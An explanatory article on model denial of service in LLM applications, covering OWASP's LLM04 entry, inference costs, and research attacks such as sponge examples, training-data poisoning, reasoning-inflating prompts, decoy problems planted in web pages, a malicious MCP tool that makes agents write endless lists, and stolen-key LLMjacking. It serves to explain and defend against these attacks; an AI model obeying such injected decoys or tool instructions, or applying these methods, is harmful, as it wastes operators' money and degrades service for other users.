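# Model Denial of Service in the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications

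## The 2023 OWASP entry and what it costs to run a language model

Model denial of service is a security risk in applications built on large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An attacker sends requests, or plants text that the application will later read, to make the model do far more work than usual. The service then slows down, stops answering or becomes too expensive to run. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit community that publishes free guidance on secure software, named the risk and ranked it fourth (LLM04) in its 2023 list of the ten most critical risks to LLM applications. Sauter's *Beyond DoS* explains that the 2025 edition replaced the entry with a broader one called Unbounded Consumption. In the 2026 ranking given in Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, Unbounded Consumption is sixth.

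OWASP's best-known publication is an older top ten list of risks to web applications. Jeff Williams, one of OWASP's founders, wrote the first edition in 2001, when few developers knew how to build a secure website. The LLM list copies the older list's format. Steve Wilson, the LLM project's lead, recalls in the O'Reilly book chapter *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* that in spring 2023 he collected research papers, summarised them with ChatGPT, and then gave it a few entries from the web list and asked for a draft in the same style. He sent the draft to Williams without mentioning that ChatGPT had written most of it, and Williams encouraged him to continue.

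Volunteers then took over, and by the July draft, version 0.5, the group had over 370 members (OWASP, 2023). By version 1.1, published on October 16, it had nearly 500 experts, of whom more than 125 contributed actively (OWASP, 2023). They brainstormed for a month, wrote up 43 threats and cut these to ten in several rounds of voting, after which sub-teams and the public reviewed each entry. They wanted to give practical guidance to developers who were adding language models to products faster than anyone was writing security rules for them. Because the ranking is based on votes rather than counts of incidents or losses, Model Denial of Service's fourth place shows what informed people worried about in 2023 and can't be used to estimate how often such attacks happen or what they cost.

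### What a request uses up

Whether an input can exhaust a model depends on how the model uses its resources. Language models process text as tokens, which are often parts of words. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimates in *Pricing* that a token is roughly four characters of English. The context window is the largest number of tokens, input and output together, that a model can handle in one request.

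A model answers a request in two phases. In the first, called prefill, it processes the whole input. Much of this work grows in proportion to the input's length, but attention, which relates each token to the tokens before it, grows with the square of the length because it works on pairs of tokens. An input a hundred times longer needs about ten thousand times as much attention work.

In the second phase, decode, the model produces its output one token at a time, and each token normally takes another pass through the network. A 10,000-token answer therefore needs about 10,000 sequential passes. The model stops when it emits an end-of-sequence token, which marks the end of its output, or hits a limit. Many current models also write reasoning tokens to work through the problem before answering. These take as much computation to produce as any other output, though the user may never see them.

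Memory is the other constraint. To avoid redoing earlier work at every pass, the server stores two lists of numbers for each token, a key and a value, in every layer of the network. Take a model with 32 layers, 8 key-value heads (parallel sets of keys and values) of dimension 128, and 16-bit numbers, which occupy 2 bytes each. One token then needs

2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes, or 128 KiB.

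A request that fills a window of 131,072 tokens needs 16 GiB of memory. A processor with 80 GiB could hold five such requests if it held nothing else, including the model. The same memory could hold about 650 requests of 1,000 tokens.

Long requests slow the service for other users because servers process requests in batches. At each decode step, the processor has to load the model's weights from memory, which is slow, but one load can serve many users at once. A long request takes memory that dozens of short requests could have shared, so other users wait longer to join the batch. It also lengthens each step, because attention has to read all the stored keys and values, so users already in the batch wait longer for the next word.

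An operator who rents a model by the token sees the same effect in the bill. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for the company's most capable generally available model. The model's context window holds a million tokens, and a single request can generate up to 128,000 of them, according to Anthropic's *Context windows*. A request with 872,000 tokens of input and the full 128,000 of output would cost $6.98 plus $5.12, or about $12.10. An everyday exchange of 1,000 tokens in and 500 out costs 2.8 cents. The long request costs about 430 times as much, and to send it an attacker needs only about 3.5 megabytes of text and a question that calls for a very long answer.

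### The definition and its examples

OWASP's *LLM04* describes a risk that arises when an attacker uses a model in a way that "consumes an exceptionally high amount of resources". Service gets worse for the attacker and for other users, and costs may rise. This agrees with the account above. OWASP adds, as an emerging concern, that an attacker might interfere with or manipulate the context window. It correctly defines the window as a fixed property of the model's architecture but does not explain what manipulating it would mean.

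Only two of the six examples that follow were in the July draft, when the entry was called simply Denial of Service. The four added later all concern the context window and are generally weaker.

Both of the original examples are sound. One is a query that fills a queue with tasks in software such as LangChain, a framework for building LLM applications, or AutoGPT, a program that has a model set itself tasks and carry them out. Each task requires at least one more call to the model, so a single sentence from the attacker can make the application send hundreds of requests. The attacker does not have to be the user. In one of OWASP's scenarios, a tool gathering information to answer a harmless question processes text on a web page that leads it to request many more pages. The July draft adds that the same text will also harm other tools that encounter it.

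The other original example is a query with unusual orthography or character sequences. A tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, uses few tokens for common words but breaks rare strings into many, so a short message can become a long input. OWASP qualifies this example with "perhaps" and took the idea from research on sponge examples, which are inputs crafted to maximise a network's energy use or delay. The effect is real, but limiting input length by tokens rather than characters makes it much less of a threat.

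The flood of variable-length inputs, one of the later additions, is partly sound. OWASP describes inputs of different lengths that each "just reach" the limit of the window, but inputs that all reach the limit have nearly the same length. Each part of the description makes sense on its own. An input just below the limit takes the most memory and attention computation of any the server will accept, as explained earlier. Inputs of mixed lengths can also waste work on a server that pads every request in a batch to the length of the longest, though modern serving software largely avoids such padding.

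In a related scenario, an attacker sends a series of inputs just below the limit to exhaust the "available context window capacity". This is mistaken, because each request has its own context window, and someone who fills one uses up only the space in that conversation. However, users do share the processors' memory and time, which a long input strains.

Recursive context expansion is the hardest example to interpret. OWASP describes input that exploits a model's recursive behaviour to force it to expand its context window repeatedly, but a model has no such mechanism, and its architecture fixes the size of the window. The example makes sense if "context" means the text in the window and the recursion happens in the application. An agent, a program that calls a model in a loop and lets it use tools, typically adds each output and each tool result to the next input. At every step in a chain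 of responses, OpenAI bills all the earlier input tokens again, even when the developer passes only a reference to the previous response.

Total cost then grows with roughly the square of the number of steps. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens. The last input is 100,000 tokens long, but the inputs together come to 2.55 million, which cost $20.40 at Fable 5.2's input price. Caching reduces this a good deal, since Anthropic charges only $0.20 per million for tokens that its servers have recently processed and stored, but the cost still grows in the same way. An attacker who can keep such a loop going, for example with a web page that always points to another page, can carry out a real version of the attack OWASP seems to have had in mind.

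### Input longer than the window

The two remaining examples, continuous input overflow and repetitive long inputs, are nearly the same. In both, the attacker keeps sending text that exceeds the context window. OWASP says that continuous input overflow makes the model consume excessive resources, but this is mostly not true of the main commercial services today, because the model never processes the text.

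Anthropic returns an error, "prompt is too long", on every model when the input alone exceeds the context window. OpenAI's *Module* page on truncation, part of the reference for its Ruby library, describes a similar error as the default. Fredrik1 reports in *Gemini API* that sending some 1,400 pages of PDF to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash also produced an error, at a limit of 1,048,576 tokens. The server has to receive the text and count its tokens before refusing the request, but this takes very little work compared with prefill. Custom serving code for an open model could still have the problem OWASP describes if it doesn't check input length. On other servers, an input slightly under the limit does much more damage than one far over it, because the server rejects the longer input before prefill.

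Anthropic's models from Claude 4.5 onward accept a request if the input fits in the context window, even if the input plus the requested output does not, and generate until the window is full. An attacker can therefore gain much from an input just short of the limit, while exceeding the limit gains nothing.

Over-long input becomes expensive again when software trims it to fit instead of letting the request fail. OpenAI offers an "auto" setting that drops the oldest items of a conversation until the rest fits, which turns what might have been a free error into a request that nearly fills the window. Dropping those items may also prevent caching, which depends on the beginning of the input staying the same. A commenter in the OpenAI forum thread *How to replicate last_messages truncation from Assistants in Responses API?* complains that every further call then costs the full price at the maximum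 length. This is one user's account, but the mechanism is plausible. The agent framework Strands Agents also trims the oldest messages after an overflow until the request fits.

Other software selects parts of a long input or splits it up. Cohere's *How Does Prompt Truncation Work?* describes an automatic setting that breaks documents into chunks, ranks them by relevance and drops the least relevant, so the service does some work on text that never reaches the main model. An application that needs all of a long document sends it to the model piece by piece, and the window then no longer limits the cost. A ten-million-token upload needs at least ten requests to a model with a million-token window, and reading it once at Fable 5.2's rate costs $80, even though no single request breaks a rule.

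Summarising also costs money, because a model must read the text it shortens. OpenAI offers an option for its server to compact a conversation (replace it with a shorter representation) once it passes a set number of tokens. According to Anthropic's documentation, when input and output together would not fit, its programming agent Claude Code first retries with a smaller allowance for output, then compacts the conversation if no reduction is enough. These features are sensible for honest users with long tasks, but an attacker who can keep refilling the conversation can make the application's operator pay repeatedly for a long input and a summary. The overflow examples therefore describe a real weakness but put it in the wrong place. It lies in what the application does around the model, and whether it exists depends on the settings the developer chose.

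### Floods of traffic and the Sourcegraph incident

Denial of service is much older than language models. In its familiar form, the attacker sends so many requests, often from thousands of hijacked machines, that the server cannot keep up. Each request may be ordinary, and the harm comes from their number. Model denial of service in the strict sense works through the cost of each request, so one user sending requests at a normal pace can be enough. Suppose an application allows every user 100 requests a day. At the prices above, a user who sends 100 everyday questions costs the operator $2.80 and one who sends 100 maximal requests costs about $1,210, a difference that counting requests would not detect.

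OWASP does not distinguish between flooding a model with requests and sending it requests that each use a lot of resources. In one of its scenarios, an attacker "continuously bombards" the model using automated scripts, which would bring down most servers whatever the requests contained. Its seven recommended controls also cover both cases, limiting the number of requests a user may send and the resources each request may use. This may not matter much to a developer who wants a checklist, but it matters more to anyone who wants to know what is new about the risk, since only the resource use per request is specific to models.

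The one real incident in the entry fits neither description well. It happened at Sourcegraph, which makes code search software and a coding assistant called Cody. According to Sourcegraph's *Security update*, an engineer at the company accidentally published an access token with administrator rights in a code change on July 14, 2023. On August 30, someone used the token to become an administrator of Sourcegraph.com and raised the rate limits of a small number of users. That person, or someone connected to them, also built a proxy app that let anyone use the language model behind Sourcegraph's service. Users only had to open a free account, generate a token and ask for a higher limit. The app and its instructions drew close to two million views. Sourcegraph noticed the jump in usage and revoked the intruder's access more than six and a half hours after the break-in.

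OWASP presents this as an attack on rate limits that was "potentially causing service disruptions". Sourcegraph mentions no outage, and the only inconvenience to ordinary users it mentions came from its own response, a temporary cut in the limits for free accounts. Its account also doesn't suggest that individual requests were unusually heavy. People were using a coding assistant's model for free, and the intruder apparently wanted it to keep running. The failure was a leaked credential with too much power, and Sourcegraph probably lost money, since the model costs something every time it answers. A scanner that caught the token in July would have prevented the attack, while a strict cap on the size of each request would have done little to stop it.

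## Energy-latency attacks: inputs that make a model compute more

An energy-latency attack makes a model spend more energy or time on a request than it would on a normal request of similar size. Researchers began publishing on such attacks about three years before OWASP wrote its entry. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compares them to an older attack on ordinary software, in which a short, carefully chosen input makes an algorithm take its slowest path. The model may still answer correctly, so an operator who monitors only answer quality can miss the attack.

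The computation a request requires is roughly the number of steps multiplied by the work in each step. In a language model, a step is the pass through the network that produces one output token. In an image classifier, a step is one layer. An attacker can increase either quantity, but adding steps is the bigger threat to language models because their replies to messages of the same length can range from ten tokens to tens of thousands.

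### More work per step: sponge examples

Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Sponge Examples*, gave these inputs their name. They began with the energy a chip uses in a period t:

E = (P_static + αCV²f) × t

Here P_static is the power the chip draws regardless of activity, α is the share of its circuitry that is active, C is its capacitance, V is its voltage, and f is its clock frequency. Someone who can only send inputs can directly influence α and t.

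One way to raise α is to use an input that produces fewer zeros inside the network. Many networks use a function called ReLU, which turns every negative number into zero. Some specialised chips save energy by skipping multiplications by zero, so these inputs reduce that saving. The effect depends heavily on the chip. Gu and colleagues note that ordinary graphics processors generally don't skip scattered zeros, so these inputs don't increase their energy use in this way.

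Odd spellings, which OWASP's entry mentions, also make a model compute more, because they split into more tokens for every layer to process. In Shumailov and colleagues' example, "Athazagoraphobia" takes four tokens, but mistyping one letter raises that to seven, even though the word still has 16 characters. Single letters separated by slashes can take one token per character.

The researchers searched in two ways for the inputs that make a model compute the most. Their genetic algorithm starts with a pool of random sentences or images, measures how much computation each one requires, and keeps the most demanding tenth as parents. For text, it joins the left part of one parent to the right part of another, changes some words at random, and measures again. An attacker who can't see inside the model can measure response time, while one who has the model can estimate the number of operations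 instead.

The other search uses gradients, which measure how a small change to the input would affect the network, so the attacker needs the model's parameters. It adjusts an image to maximise Σ‖a_l‖₂, where a_l is the list of activations (the numbers a layer passes on) in layer l. Stronger activations throughout the network leave fewer zeros. The researchers used this search only on images, because you can't change a word by a tiny amount.

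Language models were far more vulnerable than image models. For each task, the table gives the energy that attack inputs used on a graphics processor at the largest input size tested, as a multiple of the energy used by natural text of the same size.

| Task | Random text | Sponge example |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 13.5 | 26.6 |
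| Translating English to French | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| Translating English to German (2018 model) | 1.4 | 30.8 |

On the grammar task, where the model writes no text, random characters did almost as much damage as an optimised attack. In the German translation, random text hardly mattered and the sponge example used 31 times the normal energy. Random text also splits into many tokens, so most of that increase probably came from longer translations, which the researchers name as one of the causes. The best-known result of the sponge paper therefore owes more to extra steps than to extra work per step. (The abstract on the paper's listing page still gives a factor of 10 to 200, Shumailov and colleagues' earlier figure. The revised paper of 2021 gives 30.)

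Sponge examples were much less effective on models other than the one used to find them. Those found on one translation model raised energy use or running time by a factor of 1.6 to 3.3 on others. On images, the increase was only 1 to 3%, measured on a simulated chip that skips calculations with zeros. *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (Müller and Quiring, 2024) later examined how uniform surfaces in an image affect the number of zeros in the model's activations, and derived simpler attacks that worked about as well in a fraction of the computing time.

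Shumailov and colleagues also tested a commercial service, Microsoft's Azure translator. They ran the genetic search four times from scratch, sending 50-character inputs one at a time and using only response time to guide it. Response time rose from an average of 1 millisecond on natural text to as much as 6 seconds, and some translations were thousands of characters long.

The resulting factor of 6,000 may be inflated. The 1-millisecond baseline is surprisingly fast for a translation, since an ordinary sentence took about 56 milliseconds on the researchers' own graphics card. They suspected that Azure was storing and reusing earlier results, which would make the baseline too low. The 6-second figure is more reliable, and still remarkably long for such a short text. The researchers deliberately kept the load low, so the test could not show whether other customers would have noticed an attack.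 They reported the problem to Microsoft.

An attacker with access to training can make a model compute more on every input. In *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022) did this by controlling a few of the model's updates during training, as an untrusted contractor might. The poisoned model produced so few zeros that specialised chips, which save energy by skipping zeros, lost almost all of that saving. *Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning* (2023) extended the method to phones and similar devices, whose batteries it can drain. Sponge poisoning avoids the slow search for an input that makes the model compute more, but an operator who trains a model in-house on trusted data is much less exposed.

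### More steps: keeping the model from stopping

Adaptive networks save computation by skipping layers or stopping early when an input is easy. *ILFO* (Haque et al., 2020) changed images slightly so that such a network ran parts it would normally have skipped. DeepSloth (Hong et al., 2020) kept the network's confidence too low for it to exit early, so the image passed through more layers. Neither attack can make the network do more computation than it would without skipping or early exits.

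The potential increase in computation is much larger for models that write text. In *NMTSloth*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022) analysed 1,455 public translation systems and concluded that an attacker could exploit how these systems stop generating text. Developers can't predict how long a good translation will be, so they tend to set a high maximum length and rely on the end-of-sequence token to stop the model sooner.

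NMTSloth delays the end-of-sequence token by making very small changes to the input sentence. It first has the model translate the sentence and records the probabilities of the end-of-sequence token and the chosen token at each output position. It then tries to lower both. Lowering the first makes the model less likely to stop, and lowering the second pushes the model toward a different translation, since each token depends on the ones before it.

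Next, the program uses gradients to find the input token with the most influence on these probabilities. It makes several altered versions of the sentence by inserting a character at that point, replacing the token, or substituting a word of the same grammatical type. It runs each version through the model, keeps the one with the longest output, and repeats until it has made the permitted number of changes. On a phone, processing the resulting sentences used more than 30 times as much battery power as processing normal ones.

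The same idea works with images. Chen et al. (2022), in *NICGSlowDown*, made changes too small for people to notice that raised the response time of image-captioning models by up to 484%, to nearly six times normal. Gao et al. (2024), in *Verbose Images*, slowed larger vision-language models, which can discuss a picture as well as caption it, by altering pixels to make the end-of-sequence token less likely. All these attacks use gradients, so the researchers developed them on models they could run themselves.

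In *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks against Large Language Models* (2024), Gao and colleagues also produced the effect through training data, using a method they call P-DoS. They found that a model told to repeat a word forever usually stops at about the length of the longest answers in its fine-tuning data (the examples that adapt a trained model to a task). Adding one poisoned example with a very long, repetitive answer was enough to break this limit.

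The researchers carried out this attack on a commercial model, poisoning a copy of GPT-4o through OpenAI's fine-tuning service for less than a dollar. The copy then repeated itself up to its output limit of about 16,000 tokens, roughly 32 times the 500 or so it produced before the poisoning. The attack affects only the poisoned copy, so other users of GPT-4o are safe. The likely victim is a company that fine-tunes a model on text from outsiders, such as customer conversations, without checking it.

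### Overthinking and unbounded drift in current models

In *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) divide attacks by what keeps the model writing. In overthinking, the model stays on the task and can still stop normally, but it writes much more than the task needs. In unbounded drift, the model no longer follows the task or no longer tends to finish as it usually would, and it typically repeats itself or loops. An answer can begin as overthinking and turn into drift.

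P-DoS is a clear case of drift. By these definitions, attacks that suppress the end-of-sequence token also seem closer to drift, though Zhang and colleagues classify the image versions as overthinking. The distinction matters in practice because a loop is usually easy to recognise, while excessive reasoning can look like the reasoning a hard problem needs.

Zhang and colleagues also class *ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) as overthinking, but it fits that category only loosely. The attack searches for any string of 20 tokens that produces a long answer, whether or not the string contains a sensible task. Li, Wang and colleagues describe the outputs as redundant in meaning but not simply repetitive, which puts them somewhere between the two categories.

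ThinkTrap searches for prompts that produce long answers from models the attacker can only query. Searching directly over tokens is slow, because changing one token can alter the answer unpredictably, so ThinkTrap searches over a list of 20 numbers instead. A fixed random matrix expands the list into the numbers that would represent 20 tokens inside a model, about 82,000 if each token takes 4,096. For each position, ThinkTrap picks the real token with the closest representation, using an open model's vocabulary in place of the target's. It then sends the prompt, counts the tokens in the answer and moves the search towards the numbers that produced the longest answers.

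The researchers tried this in mid-2025 on eight models through a commercial service that passes requests to many providers. The models included DeepSeek R1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and an OpenAI model they call GPT-o4 (probably o4-mini, judging by the price). The researchers capped every answer at 4,096 tokens. On four of the models, including Gemini, the search used about 10,000 tokens to reach the cap, and on the others it used up to 100,000. In their conference talk in February 2026, Li and colleagues said that finding a prompt typically cost 10 to 50 cents.

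A 4,096-token answer to a 20-token prompt is an amplification of about 205, but the amplification is much smaller when measured against normal use. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *ReasoningBomb* that ten models wrote an average of almost 4,300 tokens per answer on SimpleBench, a set of harmless reasoning questions. Because of the cap on answer length, we also don't know how much longer the ThinkTrap answers would have become. The live tests show that the search can cheaply find prompts that produce long answers, but they don't demonstrate the "infinite thinking" in ThinkTrap's title.

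ThinkTrap's most alarming result, a fall in throughput to 1% of normal, comes from servers that the researchers ran themselves. In one test, they ran a model with 8 billion parameters on four consumer graphics cards and allowed it to write up to 32,768 tokens. They sent it ten attack prompts a minute, each of which caused about four minutes of computation. After 80 prompts, memory ran out and many requests failed.

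This was a very small server. Ten prompts a minute slowed it down significantly, even when the researchers limited answers to 256 tokens. One user sending prompts at that rate would be unlikely to have a similar effect on a large provider, which has far more capacity. The test is more relevant to a company or university that runs an open model on a few processors.

The prompts also transfer poorly. Those found for this model mostly produced fewer than 800 tokens on unrelated models, and even on others from its own base family, Llama. They worked much better on models fine-tuned on the same DeepSeek R1 data, so Li and colleagues infer that the weakness probably comes from that data. An attacker would then have to repeat the search for most new models, but each search costs less than a dollar, so this is hardly an obstacle.

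In ReasoningBomb, a purer case of overthinking, Liu and colleagues train one model to write short, natural-sounding puzzles that make other models reason for as long as possible. Better attacks take longer to test because the attacker has to wait for the victim model to finish. The wait they measured grew from 23 to 191 seconds as the prompts improved.

The attacking model, which writes the puzzles, is trained on predicted answer lengths, so the puzzles don't have to be answered during training. An open model processes each puzzle once without answering, and a small network uses its internal state to estimate how long the reasoning would be. This takes about 0.2 milliseconds. The estimates are rough, with a correlation of 0.56 with the true length on new puzzles, but training depends mainly on identifying which of two puzzles would lead to longer reasoning, and the predictor does this correctly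 about 71% of the time. The attacking model is rewarded for long predicted answers and for puzzles that differ from one another, but gets no reward for a puzzle that exceeds a set length.

Liu and colleagues tested the puzzles on seven open models and three commercial ones. The table gives the average number of tokens each commercial model generated per question, including reasoning tokens, for three kinds of harmless question and for attack puzzles of at most 256 tokens.

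| Model | Short factual questions | SimpleBench | Competition maths | ReasoningBomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 401 | 4,253 | 9,591 | 24,701 |
| GPT-5 | 1,232 | 1,505 | 2,222 | 6,783 |
| Gemini 3 | 781 | 2,411 | 11,534 | 21,646 |
| Average of all ten models | 1,158 | 4,267 | 11,926 | 18,759 |

The attack clearly works on commercial services, but the size of its effect depends on the comparison. The amplification of 287 in the abstract is the number of output tokens per input token, for puzzles that averaged 60 tokens and answers that averaged about 17,100. This ratio ranged from 39 to 640 on individual models. The abstract also reports 6 to 7 times as many tokens as benign queries, which matches the average of the factual questions and SimpleBench. Compared with competition maths, the attack produces only 1.6 times as many tokens. An attacker who copied problems from a 2024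 maths contest would therefore get nearly two-thirds as many tokens without training anything.

Output per input token is also a poor measure of harm. An earlier attack, AutoDoS, used prompts of about 5,200 tokens to make Claude write 32,285 tokens, more than ReasoningBomb did. Its ratio is only about 6 because the prompts are so long, but each request costs the provider more than a ReasoningBomb request. The ratio is useful to an attacker who pays by the token, but an operator should care more about total output.

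DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, the two models without a separate reasoning phase, generated only about 4,100 and 2,700 tokens in response to the same puzzles. An attacker can make reasoning models generate much more, because these models determine the length of their own reasoning.

Liu and colleagues measured the slowdown on a simulated server, not a commercial service. The server had eight processors and handled one request at a time. When attack puzzles made up 10% of the requests and answers could be up to 32,000 tokens long, the puzzles took 64% of the computing time and the server completed about half as many ordinary requests per minute.

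The ordinary requests in this simulation were all short factual questions, and the result follows almost directly from that choice. An attack answer is about 16 times as long as an ordinary one, so if one request in ten is an attack, attacks take about 64% of the total. If the ordinary requests had been competition maths problems, that share would be about 15%. Real servers also process requests in batches, so the other requests would not all have to wait for a long answer to finish.

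## Denial of wallet: attacks on the bill

A denial-of-wallet attack runs up the victim's charges on a service billed by use. The term comes from serverless computing, in which a cloud provider runs a developer's code whenever a request arrives, adds machines as traffic grows and charges for each run. On a rented server with a fixed monthly price, a flood of requests takes the site down but doesn't raise the rent. A serverless site can absorb the same flood without visitors noticing, but the owner pays for every request.

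Language models billed by the token have the same weakness. Gu and colleagues point out that extra computation doesn't always bring a system down. The outcome depends partly on the system's spare capacity and on whether existing limits cut the work short. Spare capacity doesn't reduce the customer's bill, because the provider charges for everything it processes. A spending cap limits the bill, but the service stops when spending reaches the cap, so the attacker may cause an outage instead.

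The attack works only if someone other than the attacker pays. A person who sends ReasoningBomb's puzzles to a model through their own token-billed account pays for the long answers, but if they send them to a company's free chatbot, the company pays. The table compares this direct route with three others.

| Route | Who sends the request | Who pays | What the attacker spends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy requests to a public application | The attacker | The application's operator | Little or nothing, if access is free |
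| Decoy problem planted in a web page | An honest user | The operator of the application that reads the page | The effort of writing and placing the decoy once |
| Malicious tool for agents | An honest user, whose agent then calls the tool | Whoever funds the agent | The cost of running a small server |
| Stolen key | The thief or the thief's customers | Usually the owner of the account | The effort of finding or stealing the key |

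Who pays can also depend on the contract. Someone who runs an agent on their own token-billed account pays for its extra tokens. With a flat monthly subscription, the user only waits longer, and the company selling the subscription covers the cost.

### Decoy problems in web pages

*OverThink* (Kumar et al., 2025) presents an attack that an operator can't stop by banning accounts that keep sending heavy requests, because the requests come from honest users. The attack targets applications in which a reasoning model reads text from outsiders, such as an assistant that searches the web before it answers.

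The attacker writes a decoy, a harmless problem that takes a lot of reasoning to solve. It might be a Markov decision process, in which the solver must find the best action in each of several situations when the results are partly random. The attacker then optimises the decoy to make the model reason for as long as possible, and places it on a page the application is likely to read. The decoy is a prompt injection, text that arrives as data but that the model treats as an instruction.

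Later, a user asks an ordinary question, and the application sends it to the model along with the page. The model works through the decoy in its reasoning, which the user often can't see, and then answers the question as usual. The user may notice a delay. The operator pays for the extra reasoning tokens and has no wrong answer to investigate.

The decoy contains nothing offensive or dangerous, so a filter for harmful content has little to detect. Kumar and colleagues tried filtering, paraphrasing and guardrails against prompt injection, and found them largely ineffective.

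The attack multiplied the number of reasoning tokens by up to 46 on SQuAD, 27 on FreshQA and 12 on MuSR, which are three sets of test questions. Differences between the sets probably explain much of the gap. The answer to a SQuAD question is a phrase from a short passage, so a model normally needs very little reasoning to find it. FreshQA questions are about facts, some of which change over time. MuSR contains problems such as murder mysteries, which already require many steps. If a decoy adds a similar amount of reasoning to each question, the multiple will be largest for the questions that normally need the least. The factor of 46 is therefore a maximum for easy questions, and an operator whose users ask hard ones should expect a smaller multiple.

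The financial effect can still be large. If an easy question normally takes 300 reasoning tokens, a 46-fold increase brings it to 13,800, which raises the cost from 1.2 cents to 55 cents at Claude Fable 5.2's output price. If the application reads the poisoned page 10,000 times a day, the decoy adds about $5,400 to the daily bill. The attacker can't control how often the application reads the page, though, and would need to place the decoy somewhere popular or on many pages.

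Kumar and colleagues also reported initial results of up to 2.7 times as many reasoning tokens with images and 12.7 times with coding agents.

### Agents and tools that never finish

An attacker can run up a larger bill through an agent because the agent turns one request into many model calls. A coding agent asked to repair a failing test might call the model to choose a file, open the file, call the model again with its contents, run the test, and call the model with the error message. If the agent uses one tool at a time, a job with 30 tool calls needs about 31 model calls, and each normally includes the history of the earlier ones.

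Boyang Zhang and colleagues studied an early form of this attack in *Breaking Agents* (2024). Their attack, which they called malfunction amplification, used inputs that made agents repeat actions or wander off the task. *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) notes that these loops often make the task fail. A user whose agent never finishes will probably stop it, which limits the bill.

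Zhou and colleagues designed an attack that runs up the bill while still letting the agent finish its task. The attacker controls a server that offers a tool through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. The attacker can't change the model, the agent's instructions or the user's question, and the tool eventually returns its normal result. All of the extra expense comes from the text that the agent reads from the tool.

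The tool has the agent supply two extra arguments with each call. One is a segment number, which makes the calls look like stages of a longer procedure. The other is a "calibration sequence", a long comma-separated list that the model has to write out in full and that serves only to make it produce tokens.

When the agent sends a complete list, the server reports progress and requests the next segment. If the model shortens the list or gets the format wrong, the server requests the same segment again. The server returns the real result only after it receives a valid list for the last segment, and the agent can then answer the user correctly.

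This gets around a limit on the length of each reply. If a model can write at most M tokens at a time, an attack that works through a single reply, as OverThink does, can produce at most M. An attack that lasts n turns can produce up to n × M. Zhou and colleagues express the attacker's goal as

maximise E[C(τ)], subject to Pr(success) ≥ p_min,

where τ is the sequence of calls and responses in one run, C(τ) is the number of output tokens the model writes during it, and p_min is the lowest acceptable chance that the agent completes the user's task. To find wording that does this, they used Monte Carlo tree search, which makes small edits, tests them and spends more of its effort on the promising ones. The edits first try to keep the agent calling the tool, and later ones try to lengthen the list.

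The researchers tested six models on 464 tasks from two collections, each of which originally involved one tool. Mistral Large had the largest increase, from an average of 87 tokens per task with the benign tool to 57,255 with the malicious one, a factor of 658. On the other collection, Llama 3.3 70B went from 260 tokens to 81,830, but it still completed 96.2% of the tasks, compared with 98.1% without the attack. The smallest average increase for any model was about 66-fold.

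Llama produced more output than Mistral, whose factor is larger only because its normal answers were so short. At Fable 5.2's output price, 57,255 tokens cost $2.29, so one task would do little harm, but a popular tool could do a lot across many tasks.

Zhou and colleagues treat the growth in input as secondary, but it could nearly double this cost. If the model generated those tokens in ten equal calls, each with all the earlier lists as input, it would process another 258,000 input tokens, which would cost $2.06 without caching.

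A victim who runs the model in-house has no token bill, but the attack takes up server capacity and can contribute to denial of service. In tests on a self-hosted server with 25 tasks running at once, the attack raised energy use by a factor of 100 to 560 and filled 35 to 74% of the key-value cache.

The experiment shows that an agent can do its job correctly and still waste almost all its tokens. It is weaker evidence about current products, because the researchers used models from 2024 and 2025 in a simulator, for safety, and a newer commercial agent might refuse to keep writing a pointless list. The attacker also has to get the server connected to the victim's agent, perhaps by impersonating a trusted server. After that, ordinary monitoring may not help much, since the prompt filters and output monitors the researchers tried seldom detected the attack.

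Extra work can also spread between agents. Zhang and colleagues describe CORBA, an attack in which a prompt copies itself from agent to agent and draws them into exchanges that waste computation.

### Stolen keys and the largest bills

LLMjacking means running language models on someone else's account with stolen keys or credentials. Attackers don't need clever prompts, because they can send as many ordinary requests as the account allows. The most detailed recent source is Google Cloud's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), published in November by Google's Threat Intelligence Group and Mandiant, its incident response business. Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, quotes its main finding that fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a single day in some incidents and totalled $1 million at some organisations before anyone cut off access. The victims were in finance,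 retail, technology and transport.

The thieves mostly got in with exposed or stolen cloud credentials. *LLMjacking* (David, 2026) describes one group that collected keys from public code on GitHub and tested each with requests for a single token of output, which the victim's detection tools missed. In several incidents, the attackers turned on an AI service that the victim had never enabled, so a company that doesn't use language models can still receive a bill for them.

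Per-account request limits did not always stop attackers. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* quotes Google's description of a "burn and rotate" method, in which an attacker kept creating and deleting short-lived service accounts to get around the limits.

Some thieves sell stolen access through services that Google calls "LLM Mixers", which pool stolen keys, measure customers' usage and hide where requests come from. One of them, Jet Night, offers an unlimited plan for about $60 a month, and Google believes that it runs on stolen keys. Sugue (2026), in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*, reports that a service with this price left one company with almost $1 million in model costs. The thieves would need to sell over 16,000 monthly subscriptions to earn that much. Their customers have no reason to limit their use, so the victim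 can lose far more than the thieves earn.

Google also found more than 500,000 calls to models in less than eight hours, or over 1,000 a minute. If those calls caused the whole loss of almost $1 million, each cost about $2. That is high, since half a million everyday exchanges at 2.8 cents each would cost only $14,000, but it is possible. At Fable 5.2's prices, $2 buys 250,000 tokens of input, which a coding agent working on a large project could send in one call. Sugue reports the number of calls and the loss separately, so the bill may have built up over more than eight hours.

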